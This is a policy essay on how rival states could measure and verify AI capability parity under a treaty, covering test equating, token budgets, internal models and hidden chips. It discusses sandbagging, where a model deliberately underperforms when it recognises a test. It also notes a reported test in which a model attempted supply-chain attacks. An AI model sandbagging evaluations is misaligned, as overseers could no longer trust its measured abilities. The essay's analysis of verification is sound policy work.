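Suppose a new test has 200 items, of which 40 are anchors. On the old scale, the anchors' average difficulty is 900 points. Testers analyse the new test separately, setting its zero at the average difficulty of all 200 items, and the anchors average −300. The anchors haven't changed, so −300 on the new scale must equal 900 on the old one, and testers add 1,200 to every new rating to convert it to the old scale. If A's model gets 150 on the new scale and B's gets −50, their ratings on the old scale are 1,350 and 1,150.

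The gap is 200 points on both scales. Equating therefore matters less for a gap rule than for a ceiling, because a gap rule can compare two models that have just taken the same test, while a ceiling must mean the same thing from year to year. If the anchors had leaked and models found them 100 points easier than before, testers would add 1,300 points to each new rating instead of 1,200. A would be rated 1,450 instead of 1,350 and would breach a ceiling of 1,400, although its model was no better.

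The states also have to keep anchors secret until they have finished reusing them, so outsiders can't check them before then. Rapid progress leaves few items that suit both generations of models. At the recent pace, if today's best model solves an anchor 12% of the time, next year's best model would solve it 88% of the time. After that the states need new anchors linked to the old ones, and each link adds error. If the margin for one link were ±30 points, it would be ±60 after four links, which is two years of half-yearly tests.

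CAISI and Epoch already link tests in a similar way, using models with scores on several benchmarks. CAISI based its July ratings on 15 benchmarks, including six older ones it kept so that earlier models would stay on the same scale. Epoch's index started with nearly 40. These scales can span years, but they depend on analysts' choices. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists a change to the index's statistical method in November 2026. A treaty would have to specify who may make such a change and whether it applies to earlier findings.

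### Tests without a top score

A test can avoid a fixed maximum score by asking for open-ended improvements, such as making a program run faster. Computers can score these tasks automatically. The test can still saturate, because physics and mathematics limit how far a solution can improve, and two models that have both found nearly the best solution will again look equal.

Unsolved problems are another source of test questions. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes a benchmark of 68 problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, all unsolved in August 2026. The mathematician Thomas Bloom chose them from 652 candidates for their importance and difficulty. A model gets $300 of computing per problem and has to write its proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68. Its lead over the four models that solved none could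 easily be luck, since two successes divided at random between two models would both go to the same model half the time. Further attempts suggest that the ability is real, because GPT-6 Astra solved one of those problems in all six attempts and the other in all four.

Like Epoch's earlier set of unsolved problems, this one had no answers to leak at the start, and neither state would have to trust the other's markers. Adamczewski and Bloom also stressed in *FrontierMath Erdős* that every model faces the same problems with the same budget, unlike in the demonstrations that AI companies publish. But the test measures both finding a proof and writing it in Lean, so a model could find a proof and still fail to write it out within the budget. OpenAI's solution to another Erdős problem took 18 pages in ordinary mathematical prose and 1.2 million lines in Lean, mainly because Lean's library lacked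 a result that the proof relied on.

Unsolved problems also run out. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) reports that AI systems, or people relying heavily on them, solved dozens in the few months before December 2026. Once someone publishes a solution, later models may train on it. Epoch AI plans to correct for this by comparing models only on problems that were still unsolved when their training data ended. Two states using this method would first have to agree on each model's training cutoff date, and each comparison would use fewer problems than the last.

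Task length can also serve as a scale. METR, an American research organisation, times skilled people on various tasks, then estimates how long a task can be before a model's success rate falls to half. If A's model manages 16-hour tasks and B's manages 4-hour ones, A is two doublings ahead. The scale has no upper end, but people have to do the tasks to time them. Having three experts do each of 50 month-long tasks would take 150 months of expert work, and models might outgrow the tasks before the experts had finished.

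In a head-to-head contest, the opponent sets the difficulty, so the test gets harder as the models improve. One model could defend a network while the other attacks it, or each could set problems that it can prove it has solved. Contests suit a rule that limits the gap between two models, but they can't support a ceiling on capability, because two models that improve together keep drawing. In cyber contests, each state would also have to show its rival how its model attacks. A leading state that wanted to look equal could lose on purpose, and that would be hard to prove from a few matches.

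### Why every new test reopens the bargain

New test items can change the measured gap even if the models stay the same. GPT-5.5 led DeepSeek V4 Pro by an average of 20 percentage points across CAISI's five domains, with almost none of that lead coming from mathematics, where both models scored near the maximum. Suppose the states had set a band of 25 points, then replaced the mathematics items with research problems on which GPT-5.5 led by 40. The average lead would rise to 27.6 points, putting the United States in breach.

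New cyber items could have just as large an effect. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests attacks on a browser component. On a version rebuilt without the historical vulnerabilities, it scored 39%, according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*. The rebuilt version can measure differences between models again, but nobody could have predicted from the old scores how it would rank two rivals. Correcting a test can be less disruptive. Digital Applied's *FrontierMath v2* (2026) found that the revised problems raised scores across the board and left the ranking broadly intact. That would reassure a researcher, but a treaty's parties would also care how much each score rose.

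Both governments would treat a technical decision about test questions as a decision about who has to slow down. The leading state would defend the old, easy mathematics test. The trailing state would have to choose between looking strong on the old test and being able to claim help under the new one.

The states could calm the argument by adjusting the band so that the new test starts with the same finding as the old one. But if the old test was already saturated, this would carry a false finding of parity into the new one. The states should change tests while the old one can still distinguish between models, and give both tests to the same models. Any disagreement between the results would then come from what the tests measure, which the negotiators could at least discuss openly.

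### Rules, commissions and expiry dates

An automatic rule would be the fastest way to renew the test. The states could write several sealed sets of items at increasing levels of difficulty and open the next set on a fixed date. Neither government could delay the opening, and both would have agreed on the items before knowing which side they would favour. However, Zero Energy was meant to be the next level of difficulty, and the models skipped that level. Test writers can't reliably judge the difficulty of items that no existing model can solve, and sealed items can't cover abilities that nobody foresaw.

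A standing technical commission could respond to surprises. Arms control treaties often have one, but its powers are usually narrow. New START, the 2010 treaty that limited American and Russian nuclear weapons, let its commission change the treaty's detailed protocol without a formal amendment, as long as the change did not affect substantive rights or obligations. New test items would rarely meet that condition, since they can determine whether a state has to hold back its best model. A two-country commission also gives each side a veto. If the old test stayed in force during a deadlock, the leading state could benefit from blocking its replacement. If the agreement lapsed instead, either state could use its veto to escape the agreement.

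A sunset clause sets a date on which something expires unless the parties renew it. A sunset clause on the whole agreement would create a regular opportunity to walk away. New START could run for ten years plus one extension of up to five, and it expired in February 2026 with no treaty to replace it. It makes more sense to put an expiry date on each finding of parity. American models were gaining 200 points every three and a half months in spring 2026, so a finding based on a 200-point parity band would soon be out of date even if the test was still good.

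These devices work best together. Findings would expire after about three months and tests after six. The commission could revise future test sets, but only before anyone had tested a model on them. If it could not agree, the next sealed set would come into use anyway. A state would then have little reason to veto a revision, because the veto would delay improvements without keeping the old test in use. The states would still need an emergency power to suspend findings, but not the rest of the agreement, when models solved a new set on the first attempt.

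### When people can no longer write or mark the items

Grading AI's solutions to maths problems is already hard. For its October test, First Proof brought 30 experts together for two days to grade solutions to ten problems, each with a known proof of 12 pages or fewer. An organiser of the previous round called this grading "a painful, thankless task" in Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet*. Checking an ordinary mathematical proof for publication usually takes six months or more, about as long as a parity test might last.

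People also struggle to write sound questions at this level. Expert mathematicians wrote and checked FrontierMath, but Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* announced in May 2026 that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch's staff then went through the flags themselves. Rival states could use AI reviewers too, but neither would accept corrections that came only from the other's model. The errors matter most near the top of the scale. If the official answer is wrong on 4% of questions, even a perfect model scores about 96%, and that 4-point loss is nearly as large as the difference between the two models on the 95% test.

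The best solution is to use tasks that are much easier to check than to do. A computer can check a Lean proof, run a program, or test whether an attack reached its target, even if no person could have found the solution. Models could also write these tasks. Each state's model might propose theorems along with sealed, machine-checked proofs, and the other state's model would have to prove them independently. Each side would again favour its own strengths, so the states would still need tasks from a neutral source.

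Much of what governments worry about is work that no program can mark, such as planning a military campaign or judging which line of research to pursue. Epoch AI cautioned that the recent acceleration it found in AI progress may not extend to tasks whose answers are harder to verify. A test made up only of checkable tasks could therefore give wrong estimates of both the pace of progress and the gap between the two countries. The states could keep a small panel of human judges for the other tasks as long as people can still tell good work from bad. Once people can't, the states could still compare their models at mathematics, programming and hacking, but an agreement about everything else would need another basis, such as limits on computing power.

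## Which models would count, and at what strength would they be tested?

The two states also have to agree on which models to test. CAISI's comparisons cover models that developers have released, at least to some customers, and assign each one to its developer's country. That is reasonable for a public ranking, but in a treaty it would leave out unreleased models that a rival has good reason to fear. It would also ignore the fact that anyone can download the leading Chinese models.

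### From public models to secret ones

Some models are available to only a few customers. Anthropic considered Claude Mythos Preview too dangerous for general release in April 2026, but CAISI included it in its July comparison. On ExploitBench, which tests browser attacks, Mythos Preview scored 57% and Z.ai's GLM-5.2 scored 21%. The next-best American model in the comparison, GPT-5.5, scored 41%. If CAISI had left out restricted models, the American lead would have been 20 points instead of 36.

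Models that have not been released have to count too. Otherwise a leading state whose advantage was close to the allowed limit could keep its next model inside the company that built it and still use it there. OpenAI disclosed a potential jump in cyber ability in August 2026, before releasing the model, but it did so voluntarily. A treaty would have to require such disclosure, although a state might still hide a model altogether. The treaty would also have to specify when a model starts to count, because a model changes throughout its training. It would be sensible to count a model from its first use for anything other than testing, since it can speed up research long before customers have access to it.

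A product name doesn't identify an entry precisely enough. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) reports that UK AISI tested two versions of Mythos Preview. *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that the earlier version took over The Last Ones, a simulated company network, in three of ten attempts, and the later version in six of ten. That is too few attempts to establish that the later version was better, but taken at face value, the improvement equals about 220 points on CAISI's scale, which would breach a 200-point band without any change of name. Scher and Thiergart pointed out that developers often alter a model between outside testing and release, and suggested limiting how much they may alter it.

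Fine-tuning, which is extra training for a particular job, produces far more versions of a model than anyone could test. The practical solution is for each state to submit the base model, from which the others derive, and for testers to fine-tune it for the abilities they want to measure.

This is also likely the most that either government would accept for military and classified systems. If an army's system is built on a general-purpose model, the states could test that model without testing the classified version. They would then know the minimum that the army's version could do, but secret data and further training might make it much better at hacking, for example, so parity on these terms would not extend to the two armies.

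Systems of many agents raise a different problem, because several copies of one model can work together. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* describes an assessment in which OpenAI let the model direct up to 64 subagents. The system found previously unknown flaws in a browser, and the human experts supervising it were not allowed to suggest ideas. If China entered one copy of a model and the United States entered 65, the result would partly measure how many copies each could run. The treaty could cap the total computing for each task and let the entrant divide it among copies. How much dividing it helps depends on the task. McFadyen and colleagues found that several short attempts worked best on self-contained questions and worst on tasks where the model has to build on its own earlier steps.

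### Does a company's model count as its state's?

Private companies own all the leading American models, so a treaty that excluded privately owned models would leave the United States with almost nothing to test. China would not accept that, even if American negotiators argued that GPT-5.5 belongs to OpenAI and not to the United States.

Chinese companies are private to varying degrees. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the House's select committee on China, wrote that state investment funds, state-owned shareholders and subsidised computing help leading Chinese developers sustain heavy losses. Ownership is therefore a poor way to decide which models count, though this support doesn't make every Chinese model a government project.

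A model should count for the state whose laws bind its developer, whether or not the government owns the model. A private company can refuse to work with the military, or go to court, but a rival planning for a crisis could not rely on that, because the government might compel the company to cooperate. The Chemical Weapons Convention works in a similar way, since each member has to apply the ban to private companies on its territory and accept inspections of their plants. Multinationals would need an extra rule. Google DeepMind, for example, has its headquarters in London but an American parent company.

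### Models a state built and models it can use

DeepSeek V4 Pro is a Chinese model by jurisdiction, but Americans can download it and run it on their own machines. American companies already use Chinese models, and the committee questioned Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor about their use of them. The gap between the two countries therefore depends on whether each is credited with the models it built or the models it can use.

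That a state "can use" a model could mean that it holds the model's weights, or only that its people can reach the model over the internet. The table applies all three definitions to CAISI's spring ratings of 1260 for GPT-5.5 and 800 for DeepSeek V4 Pro. The last column covers a hypothetical case in which China then published an open-weight model rated 1400 before any American model improved.

| Models credited to a state | Spring 2026 | After the hypothetical Chinese release |
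|---|---|---|
| Models its developers built | US ahead by 460 | China ahead by 140 |
| Models whose weights it holds | US ahead by 460 | No gap |
| Models its people can reach online | No gap | No gap |

While the best model is American and closed, access to Chinese weights doesn't change the overall gap. That access would matter if China took the lead overall or led in an ability that had its own limit. As long as China published its best model, it could never be ahead under the second definition.

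The third definition is too generous because it treats access that a rival can filter or withdraw as parity. It assumes that people in China can reach GPT-5.5, through intermediaries if necessary. The committee reported that major Chinese developers used proxy networks and fraudulent accounts to collect answers from leading American models and copy their abilities, a practice called distillation. But an American company can close an account, and its filters block some requests. The Decoder suggested that such filters may explain Kimi K3's weakness at hacking. The White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, had accused Moonshot of training the model on answers from Anthropic's Fable. If that is true, Kimi K3 would have learned little about advanced attacks, because Anthropic blocks those answers.

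The choice between the first two definitions depends on which danger a state fears. If it fears an attack using today's models, it should look at who holds the weights, because it can use a downloaded model for the same purposes as its rival. If it fears a lead that reinforces itself, it should look at who built the model, because the same engineers will probably build the next one and may not publish it. According to the committee, Beijing has reportedly considered restricting overseas access to its most advanced models. If it did, a state that relied on downloads would soon fall behind.

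The two states could therefore calculate both gaps, using the weights-based gap for the cyber limit and the developer-based gap for the AI research limit. But under the weights-based definition, a leader in breach could restore parity overnight by publishing its model, which would also give it to criminals and every other government. The committee put the cost of stripping an open model's safeguards at a few thousand dollars of computing, and UK AISI called the resulting risk of misuse "persistent and irreversible". The treaty should require the leader to share the weights with its rival alone or hold the model back.

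### Why one model has many scores

CAISI's test of GLM-5.2 shows how much a small choice can affect scores. For the mathematics benchmarks, CAISI used a prompt from Z.ai that told the model to give an explanation, a short final answer and its confidence. Without that prompt, scores were 5–10% lower. GLM-5.2 averaged 97% on those benchmarks, so if the items were equally hard, the drop would equal roughly 190 to 290 points in mathematics. A tester who had never read Z.ai's instructions could have left out the prompt in good faith.

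CAISI also ran a compressed version of the model, with its weights stored in half the space. Compression can reduce accuracy, but Z.ai appeared to be serving the same version to its own users. CAISI checked its setup by reproducing two of Z.ai's reported scores, one in science and one in mathematics. This is good evidence that the setup worked properly for short questions, but weaker evidence for long tasks, where small errors can add up.

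Safeguards affect cyber scores most. CAISI switched off the American models' system-level safeguards, such as external filters that block dangerous requests, for its tests. It left on both countries' model-level safeguards, which are the refusals a model learns in training. UK AISI and CAISI also switched off the American filters when they compared those models with Kimi K3. The public can't use the unfiltered versions, but a government probably could, so the unfiltered scores are the relevant ones for parity. Public access also varies, because OpenAI makes GPT-6 Astra refuse more cyber requests from accounts it considers high-risk.

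### How much computing to allow

The most important choice may be the computing budget. Testers usually set it in tokens, the fragments of words that models read and write. CAISI allowed 500,000 weighted tokens per task on one software benchmark and 1 million on PortBench and its hacking puzzles. UK AISI and CAISI allowed 100 million tokens for Kimi K3's attack on The Last Ones.

The figures in this apparent 200-fold range are in different units. An agent rereads much of its earlier work at every step, and CAISI's weighting mostly discounts this rereading. It counts output tokens in full, then adds 23% of distinct input tokens and 2% of all input tokens, including repeats. Suppose a model writes 300,000 tokens and reads 20 million, of which 400,000 are distinct. It has processed 20.3 million tokens, but CAISI's weighted count is only 792,000. Two governments could therefore agree on "a million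 tokens" and still have very different tests in mind.

McFadyen and colleagues measured how much six models from OpenAI and Anthropic improved when given more tokens than published tests usually allow and repeated chances to submit an answer.

| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Larger budget (tokens) | Average gain (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 ± 11.0 |
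| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 ± 10.4 |
| TerminalBench (software tasks) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 ± 1.0 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software repairs) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 ± 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical questions) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 ± 0.4 |

The FrontierMath result rests on only 12 problems, and its error range is nearly as large as the gain. The gains on the software benchmarks are small partly because those benchmarks usually have large budgets. UK AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance on the two software benchmarks by about 25%. The rules on retries also affect scores, even with the same budget. On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated attempts added 25 points when the testers told models whether each answer was correct, and 9 when they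 didn't.

Long attacks need especially large token budgets. No model that UK AISI tested finished The Last Ones with fewer than 30 million tokens. *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* found that increasing the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens brought gains of up to 59%, with no sign of levelling off. But MIRI's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* found that extra computing during a test brings diminishing returns and that scores eventually stop rising. It estimated that a developer who cuts training computation tenfold needs about 25 times as much computing during use to make up for it. A state with smaller models could therefore close some of the gap by running them for longer.

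A larger budget can also change the gap between models, because newer ones tend to make better use of it. UK AISI measured hacking tasks by how long they take a human, and estimated the task length at which models succeed 80% of the time. With a budget of 2.5 million tokens, the estimate was about 2 hours for the best current models and about 40 minutes for a slightly weaker one. With 50 million tokens, the estimates rose to about 14 hours and 4 hours. The lead therefore grew from about 80 minutes to 10 hours, while the ratio rose from about 3 to 3.5. A band defined in hours would be far more sensitive to the budget than one defined as a ratio.

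In UK AISI's comparison of open and closed models, the number of months by which open models lagged hardly depended on the token budget. On short hacking tasks, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro matched the same older closed models whether the limit was 2.5 million tokens or 50 million. But UK AISI slightly underestimated the open models, which would matter more in a treaty than in a blog post, because tuning the test setup to those models could move a close result into or out of the parity band.

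Equal numbers of tokens don't mean equal spending either. UK AISI calculated that a run of 100 million tokens, at advertised prices, cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. For $85, DeepSeek's model could process about 7 billion tokens. A dollar budget would therefore favour China, even more so if the Chinese government subsidised the price. If the budget were set in tokens, the model that does more computation per token would have the advantage. Counting computation would be fairer, but American companies would have to reveal how much their closed models use.

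### Who should try to get the best score?

Under a parity agreement, a state can benefit from a low score, so letting each state prepare its own models for testing gives the job to the side with the most reason to do it badly. The advantage of this option is that developers know their own models best, and it works in commercial contests, where everyone wants to win.

Letting the rival prepare the model gives both sides better incentives. The follower wants to show that the leader is far ahead, and the leader wants to show that the follower is close behind, so each tries to get a high score from the other's model. Each would also try to do this under a ceiling, because a high score could prove a breach. But the side with more skilled testers would have an advantage. If the leader is better at testing, it will bring out nearly all of the follower's ability, while the follower will miss some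 of the leader's, and the gap will look too small.

Access is also unequal, because American testers can retrain Chinese open-weight models as they please, but Chinese testers can't retrain closed American ones. American companies would have to allow this under some form of protection. The treaty would have to limit the retraining, or a rival could add abilities that the model never had and then accuse its owner of a breach.

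The third option is to test both states' models with the same fixed setup and budget. CAISI used the same agent software and token budgets for all the models in its DeepSeek comparison. This takes few resources and is easy to repeat. UK AISI acknowledged in May 2026 that its token cap and simple scaffold made models look weaker than they were, but kept them so that it could compare models. A fixed setup favours the models that suit it. CAISI's agent software came from Inspect, UK AISI's testing program, and Chinese developers could reasonably ask for a setup that neither side's allies had designed. A low budget would help both states pass under a ceiling, but would favour the leader under a gap rule, since a cap of 10 million tokens would have stopped every model from finishing The Last Ones.

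The states could combine the three. Testers would run a fixed setup at several budgets, such as 1 million, 10 million and 100 million tokens, and let the owner and the rival each propose a better one. The highest score would count. An owner would gain from holding back only if its rival also failed to find the missing ability. Testers should choose the best setup on practice items and run only that one on the secret test, because the best of several noisy results on the same items would, on average, overstate the model's ability. McFadyen and colleagues recommended reporting scores across a wide range of matched budgets, which would also show whether a model was still improving when its budget ran out.

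### Models that underperform on purpose

Even a determined rival may not find everything a model can do. A developer could make its model perform worse in tests than in ordinary use. A sufficiently capable model might also do this without instructions, if it recognised the test and had a reason to score low. Researchers call both sandbagging. Scher and Thiergart concluded that proving a test had drawn out a model's full ability despite the risk of sandbagging "may be impossible for sufficiently advanced AI systems".

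Deliberate underperformance makes low scores much harder to interpret than high ones. If a model proves a new theorem or breaks into a network unaided, it has the ability. If it fails, it may lack the ability, the testers may have prepared it badly, or someone may have made it fail on purpose. A test can therefore prove that a state has exceeded a capability limit, but not that it has stayed below one.

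A gap rule has an even bigger problem, because it subtracts one minimum estimate from another. Suppose A's model scores 1,200 points and B's scores 1,150, and each may be up to 100 points better than its score shows. A's true lead could be anything from −50 to 150 points. With a band of 100 points, the test could not establish parity, and adding test items would not help.

The states could widen the margin of error to allow for hidden ability, but they would need a basis for deciding how much. They could hold blind trials in which each side secretly weakens some practice models and the other side's testers try to recover the lost performance. If the testers usually came within 30 points of a model's original score, a 30-point allowance would be defensible for similar models, but it would be unreliable for a model that could analyze the test better than its testers could.

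## Could a state leave its strongest model undeclared?

Testers can look for hidden ability only in the models they receive, so a state that wanted to seem weaker could leave its best model undeclared. It wouldn't have to start a secret project, because American companies already use models they haven't released, and their own government has no reliable way of knowing what all of those models can do.

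### How far public models trail private ones

Anthropic restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview, but the model's existence was public and CAISI could test it. Outsiders knew much less about the internal Claude model behind Anthropic's November results on lattice cryptography, a family of codes meant to withstand quantum computers. They learned what it could do because the company chose to publish. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that on November 30 the company paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up. Anthropic can still use models it doesn't release, so public tests may soon understate its abilities by more than before. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that the company also delayed training its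 next model by at least six weeks, which should limit how far its private models pull ahead of its public ones.

Estimates of the usual lag between a model's internal availability and its release are scarce, and companies rarely publish the dates. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) gives the example of GPT-4, which OpenAI had internally for six months before releasing it in 2023. Competition has probably encouraged earlier releases since then, while fear of misuse and copying encourages delay.

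*AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports that 20 of the researchers interviewed gave a clear answer on whether companies would release models that can do AI research themselves. Half expected companies to keep such models internal, and a fifth expected public release. One thought a company would train a large model, keep it, and sell cheaper models that had learned from it, partly because releasing the original would let competitors copy its abilities. Others said that commercial pressure, leaks and a culture of boasting work against secrecy.

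Even a six-month lag between a country's best private and public models could reverse a finding of parity. In CAISI's spring 2026 ratings, GPT-5.5 led DeepSeek V4 Pro by 460 points, or eight months of American progress. The table shows the true gap if developers in either country had a private model six months ahead of their best public one, assuming both countries improve at the same rate.

| Who has a better private model | True American lead (points) | Equivalent American progress |
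|---|---|---|
| Neither country | 460 | 8 months |
| The United States only | 805 | 14 months |
| China only | 115 | 2 months |
| Both countries | 460 | 8 months |

With a band of 200 points, the third case would be parity and the other three would be breaches, even though the public scores are identical in all four.

There is little public evidence about unreleased Chinese models. China's leading developers have usually published the weights of their best models, which suggests that they hold back less than American companies do. But a company can publish one model while using a better one.

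A treaty would also need to define what the states must declare. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) rejects the common definition of an internally deployed model as one that nobody outside the company can use. It calls such models "unreleased" instead, because the main concerns about internal use, such as how much AI research a model automates, are the same whether or not customers can also use the model. The two states should therefore declare both their unreleased models and their largest internal uses of any model. A list of unreleased models would miss, for example, a company using thousands of copies of a public model to develop its successor.

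### Reasons to hide a model and reasons to boast

A ceiling or a gap rule gives states a reason to hide a strong model, but they might hide one even without a treaty. News of a sudden jump could provoke the preventive attack that a parity agreement is meant to prevent. The rival's spies would also learn which weights are worth stealing. A model that finds flaws in software is most useful to a military while the other side doesn't know to look for them.

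States also exaggerate their strength. At an air show in 1955, the Soviet air force reportedly flew the same few heavy bombers past foreign observers several times. American intelligence overestimated the Soviet fleet, and the United States built more bombers. After the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American investigators concluded that Saddam Hussein had allowed doubts to persist about whether he still had chemical and biological weapons, partly to deter Iran. A state that is behind in AI might exaggerate to deter a rival or to claim equal status in negotiations. The leading state might also exaggerate, to persuade its rival that racing is hopeless.

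Testing prevents only some bluffing. A state can't get a high score with a model it doesn't have, but nobody can disprove its hint that it has a stronger, undeclared model. The rival might believe the hint and start a secret project in response. One remedy would be to treat any official claim of a stronger model as a declaration, which would give the other side the right to test that model.

Political scientists Brendan Green and Austin Long studied how the United States handled secret military capabilities during the Cold War. Revealing a capability can influence a rival in peacetime, they argued, but it also gives the rival time to counter it. By that reasoning, states should be most secretive about hacking, because a defender who learns of an attack can often block it. They have less reason to hide a general lead in research, since a rival can know about the lead without knowing how to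 close it.

Even a state that is complying may resist inspection. Political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argued in 2020 that arms control is rare because the openness that would prove a state's compliance can also endanger its security. AI seems especially prone to this problem. Inspectors who could confirm that a data centre was not running an undeclared model would also learn the centre's location, how many chips it had and perhaps how its owner protected them. A rival could use that knowledge to steal weights or plan sabotage.

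*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) describes a similar tension in a world where states restrain each other by threatening to sabotage AI projects. Security would have to be strong enough to keep models from criminals and terrorists, but weak enough for rival governments to see each other's progress. No company could reliably aim for a level in between. A treaty would do better to grant inspectors specific, limited access and let companies protect everything else as well as they can.

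### Do governments know what their own companies have?

A government can declare only the models it knows about. In the United States, no federal law appears to require companies to report every powerful model they train or use. An executive order of October 2023 required companies to report the largest training runs, but Trump revoked it in January 2025. In September 2026, Trump and six AI companies signed an accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves," and *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) described it as voluntary.

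*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes stricter legislation, including embedded evaluators who would work inside a company with about as much access as its employees. Anthropic has already begun working with some. Ortutay reported that Amodei also wanted mandatory testing by government agencies or organisations they license. Embedded evaluators would be valuable for a treaty because they could notice a model before its developer decided to announce it. But a company that grants access voluntarily could withdraw it in a dispute, so a rival state would put more trust in a legal right of access.

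California goes further than the federal government. Its law SB 53, in effect since January 2026, requires the largest developers to send the state's emergency services office regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. These summaries could alert officials to a dangerous internal model, but they are not an inventory of models or a set of scores. They also go to a state office, whereas the federal government would sign any treaty.

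*Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) identifies two weaknesses that would matter for a treaty. Companies can describe the everyday use of an internal system as research, which many rules exempt. Regulators also can't find out independently which internal systems exist, and without that information they can't exercise the oversight that would reveal it. An initial inventory of these systems, with a legal penalty for omissions, would be one way around this problem.

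European law is only a partial model. The EU's AI Act mainly covers AI that companies sell or put into service in Europe, and it excludes systems used exclusively for military or national security. How far it covers a model that never leaves the company is open to interpretation. In China, the registration and testing duties that Sheehan described come largely from rules for services offered to the public. The 2023 measures on generative AI exempt organisations that develop or use the technology without offering it to the public in China. Beijing may learn more through state investors or informal contacts with companies, but a foreign government could not rely on that.

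Even the developer may not know how strong its private model is. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) points out that the public usually learns about a model's abilities around the time of its release, but that companies may assess internal models less thoroughly than released ones. An honest declaration could therefore understate a model's abilities. To prevent this, the treaty could require a standard test before a company uses a new model for research and again after any major change.

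Before they could exchange reliable lists, both governments would need domestic reporting laws and would need to decide which office vouches for the list. In the United States, the right office is less clear than it was, because staff at CAISI, now renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, have been reporting informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). If a company hid a model from its own government, the treaty should distinguish that from a deliberate breach by the state, but it should still count the model when calculating the gap, because the rival faces the same danger in either case.

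### How an undeclared model might come to light

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides verification into two jobs. The first is to check that a state used its declared computing as described. The second is to check that nothing is missing from the declaration, which means accounting for all the work in known data centres and looking for hidden data centres or collections of chips. A benchmark helps only with the first job, so the second requires evidence from outside the test.

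Models that many people use are the easiest to notice, because customers talk about them, researchers test them and journalists write about them. A government could also notice an unreleased model from its effects, for example if a company's products suddenly improved or its researchers published results that its declared models could not produce. Such evidence would be a reason to suspect an undeclared model but rarely proof of one, since the cause might be a better scaffold or a talented team.

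Employees are the best source on models that stay inside a company. Baker and colleagues considered whistleblower programmes relatively simple and ready to use, but were uncertain how effective they would be, because that depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are. A small change in willingness to report can matter a lot. Suppose 200 people know about an undeclared model and each has a 0.5% chance of reporting it within a year. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one reports it is 63%. Doubling each person's chance to 1%, perhaps by offering better legal protection, raises that to 87%.

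Colleagues influence each other's decisions to report a violation, and people on a secret military project may be unusually loyal. A Chinese engineer could also expect harsher punishment and less public support than an American one, who might go to the press or to Congress. The two states would therefore not have an equal chance of discovering a violation, even if a treaty gave their employees equal rights to report one.

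Inspectors could also interview staff. Scher and Thiergart expected both interviews and whistleblower programmes to be effective, and noted that both have strong precedent in other agreements. Baker and colleagues were more cautious about interviews, because nobody knows how well people involved in a violation could lie. Inconsistent answers would at least show inspectors where to look next.

Governments can gather intelligence without the rival's permission. Barnett and Scher suggested tracking data centres and chip production, and watching for experts who stop publishing or disappear from public life. In 1942, for example, the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, and wrote to Stalin that they were probably working on a bomb. But intelligence is hard to use in a treaty dispute, because third parties can't easily verify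 it and a government may not be able to show its evidence without exposing the source.

Computing records could provide more neutral evidence. Suppose a declared data centre has 50,000 AI chips, which provide 36 million chip-hours in a 30-day month, but its owner's records account for only 33 million. The missing 3 million chip-hours equal about 4,200 chips running all month. Baker and colleagues designed their methods to oversee thousands of chips running for several months, so a shortfall of that size would need explaining if it continued. The cause could be innocent, such as repairs or idle machines. Inspectors would also have to verify the records, which is a separate technical problem.

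This method works only for data centres that inspectors know about. Scher and Thiergart considered tracking AI chips from the factory more promising than searching for secret data centres, because only a few companies make the chips and the equipment needed to produce them. Inspectors could start by counting chips and installing cameras, without waiting for new technology. The count would have to include chips sold before the agreement, and the first declaration would have to include models trained before it, because later records would cover neither.

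AI research is one of the hardest uses of an undeclared model to detect, and it is the use that a state worried about a self-reinforcing lead most needs to catch. A company that sells access to a model exposes it to customers, but a company that uses it for research can keep both the model and its results secret. The research may run on the same chips as declared experiments, and the main sign of it is faster progress. By the time outsiders can measure that progress, the undeclared model may have helped build a better one.

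Hacking is similarly hard to attribute to an AI system. Intelligence agencies already hide their operations, and a victim who finds a break-in may be unable to tell whether a person or an AI system discovered the flaw. Anthropic published its cryptography papers because it wanted experts to examine the results. A government that had found a usable attack with the same model would have had good reason to keep it secret.

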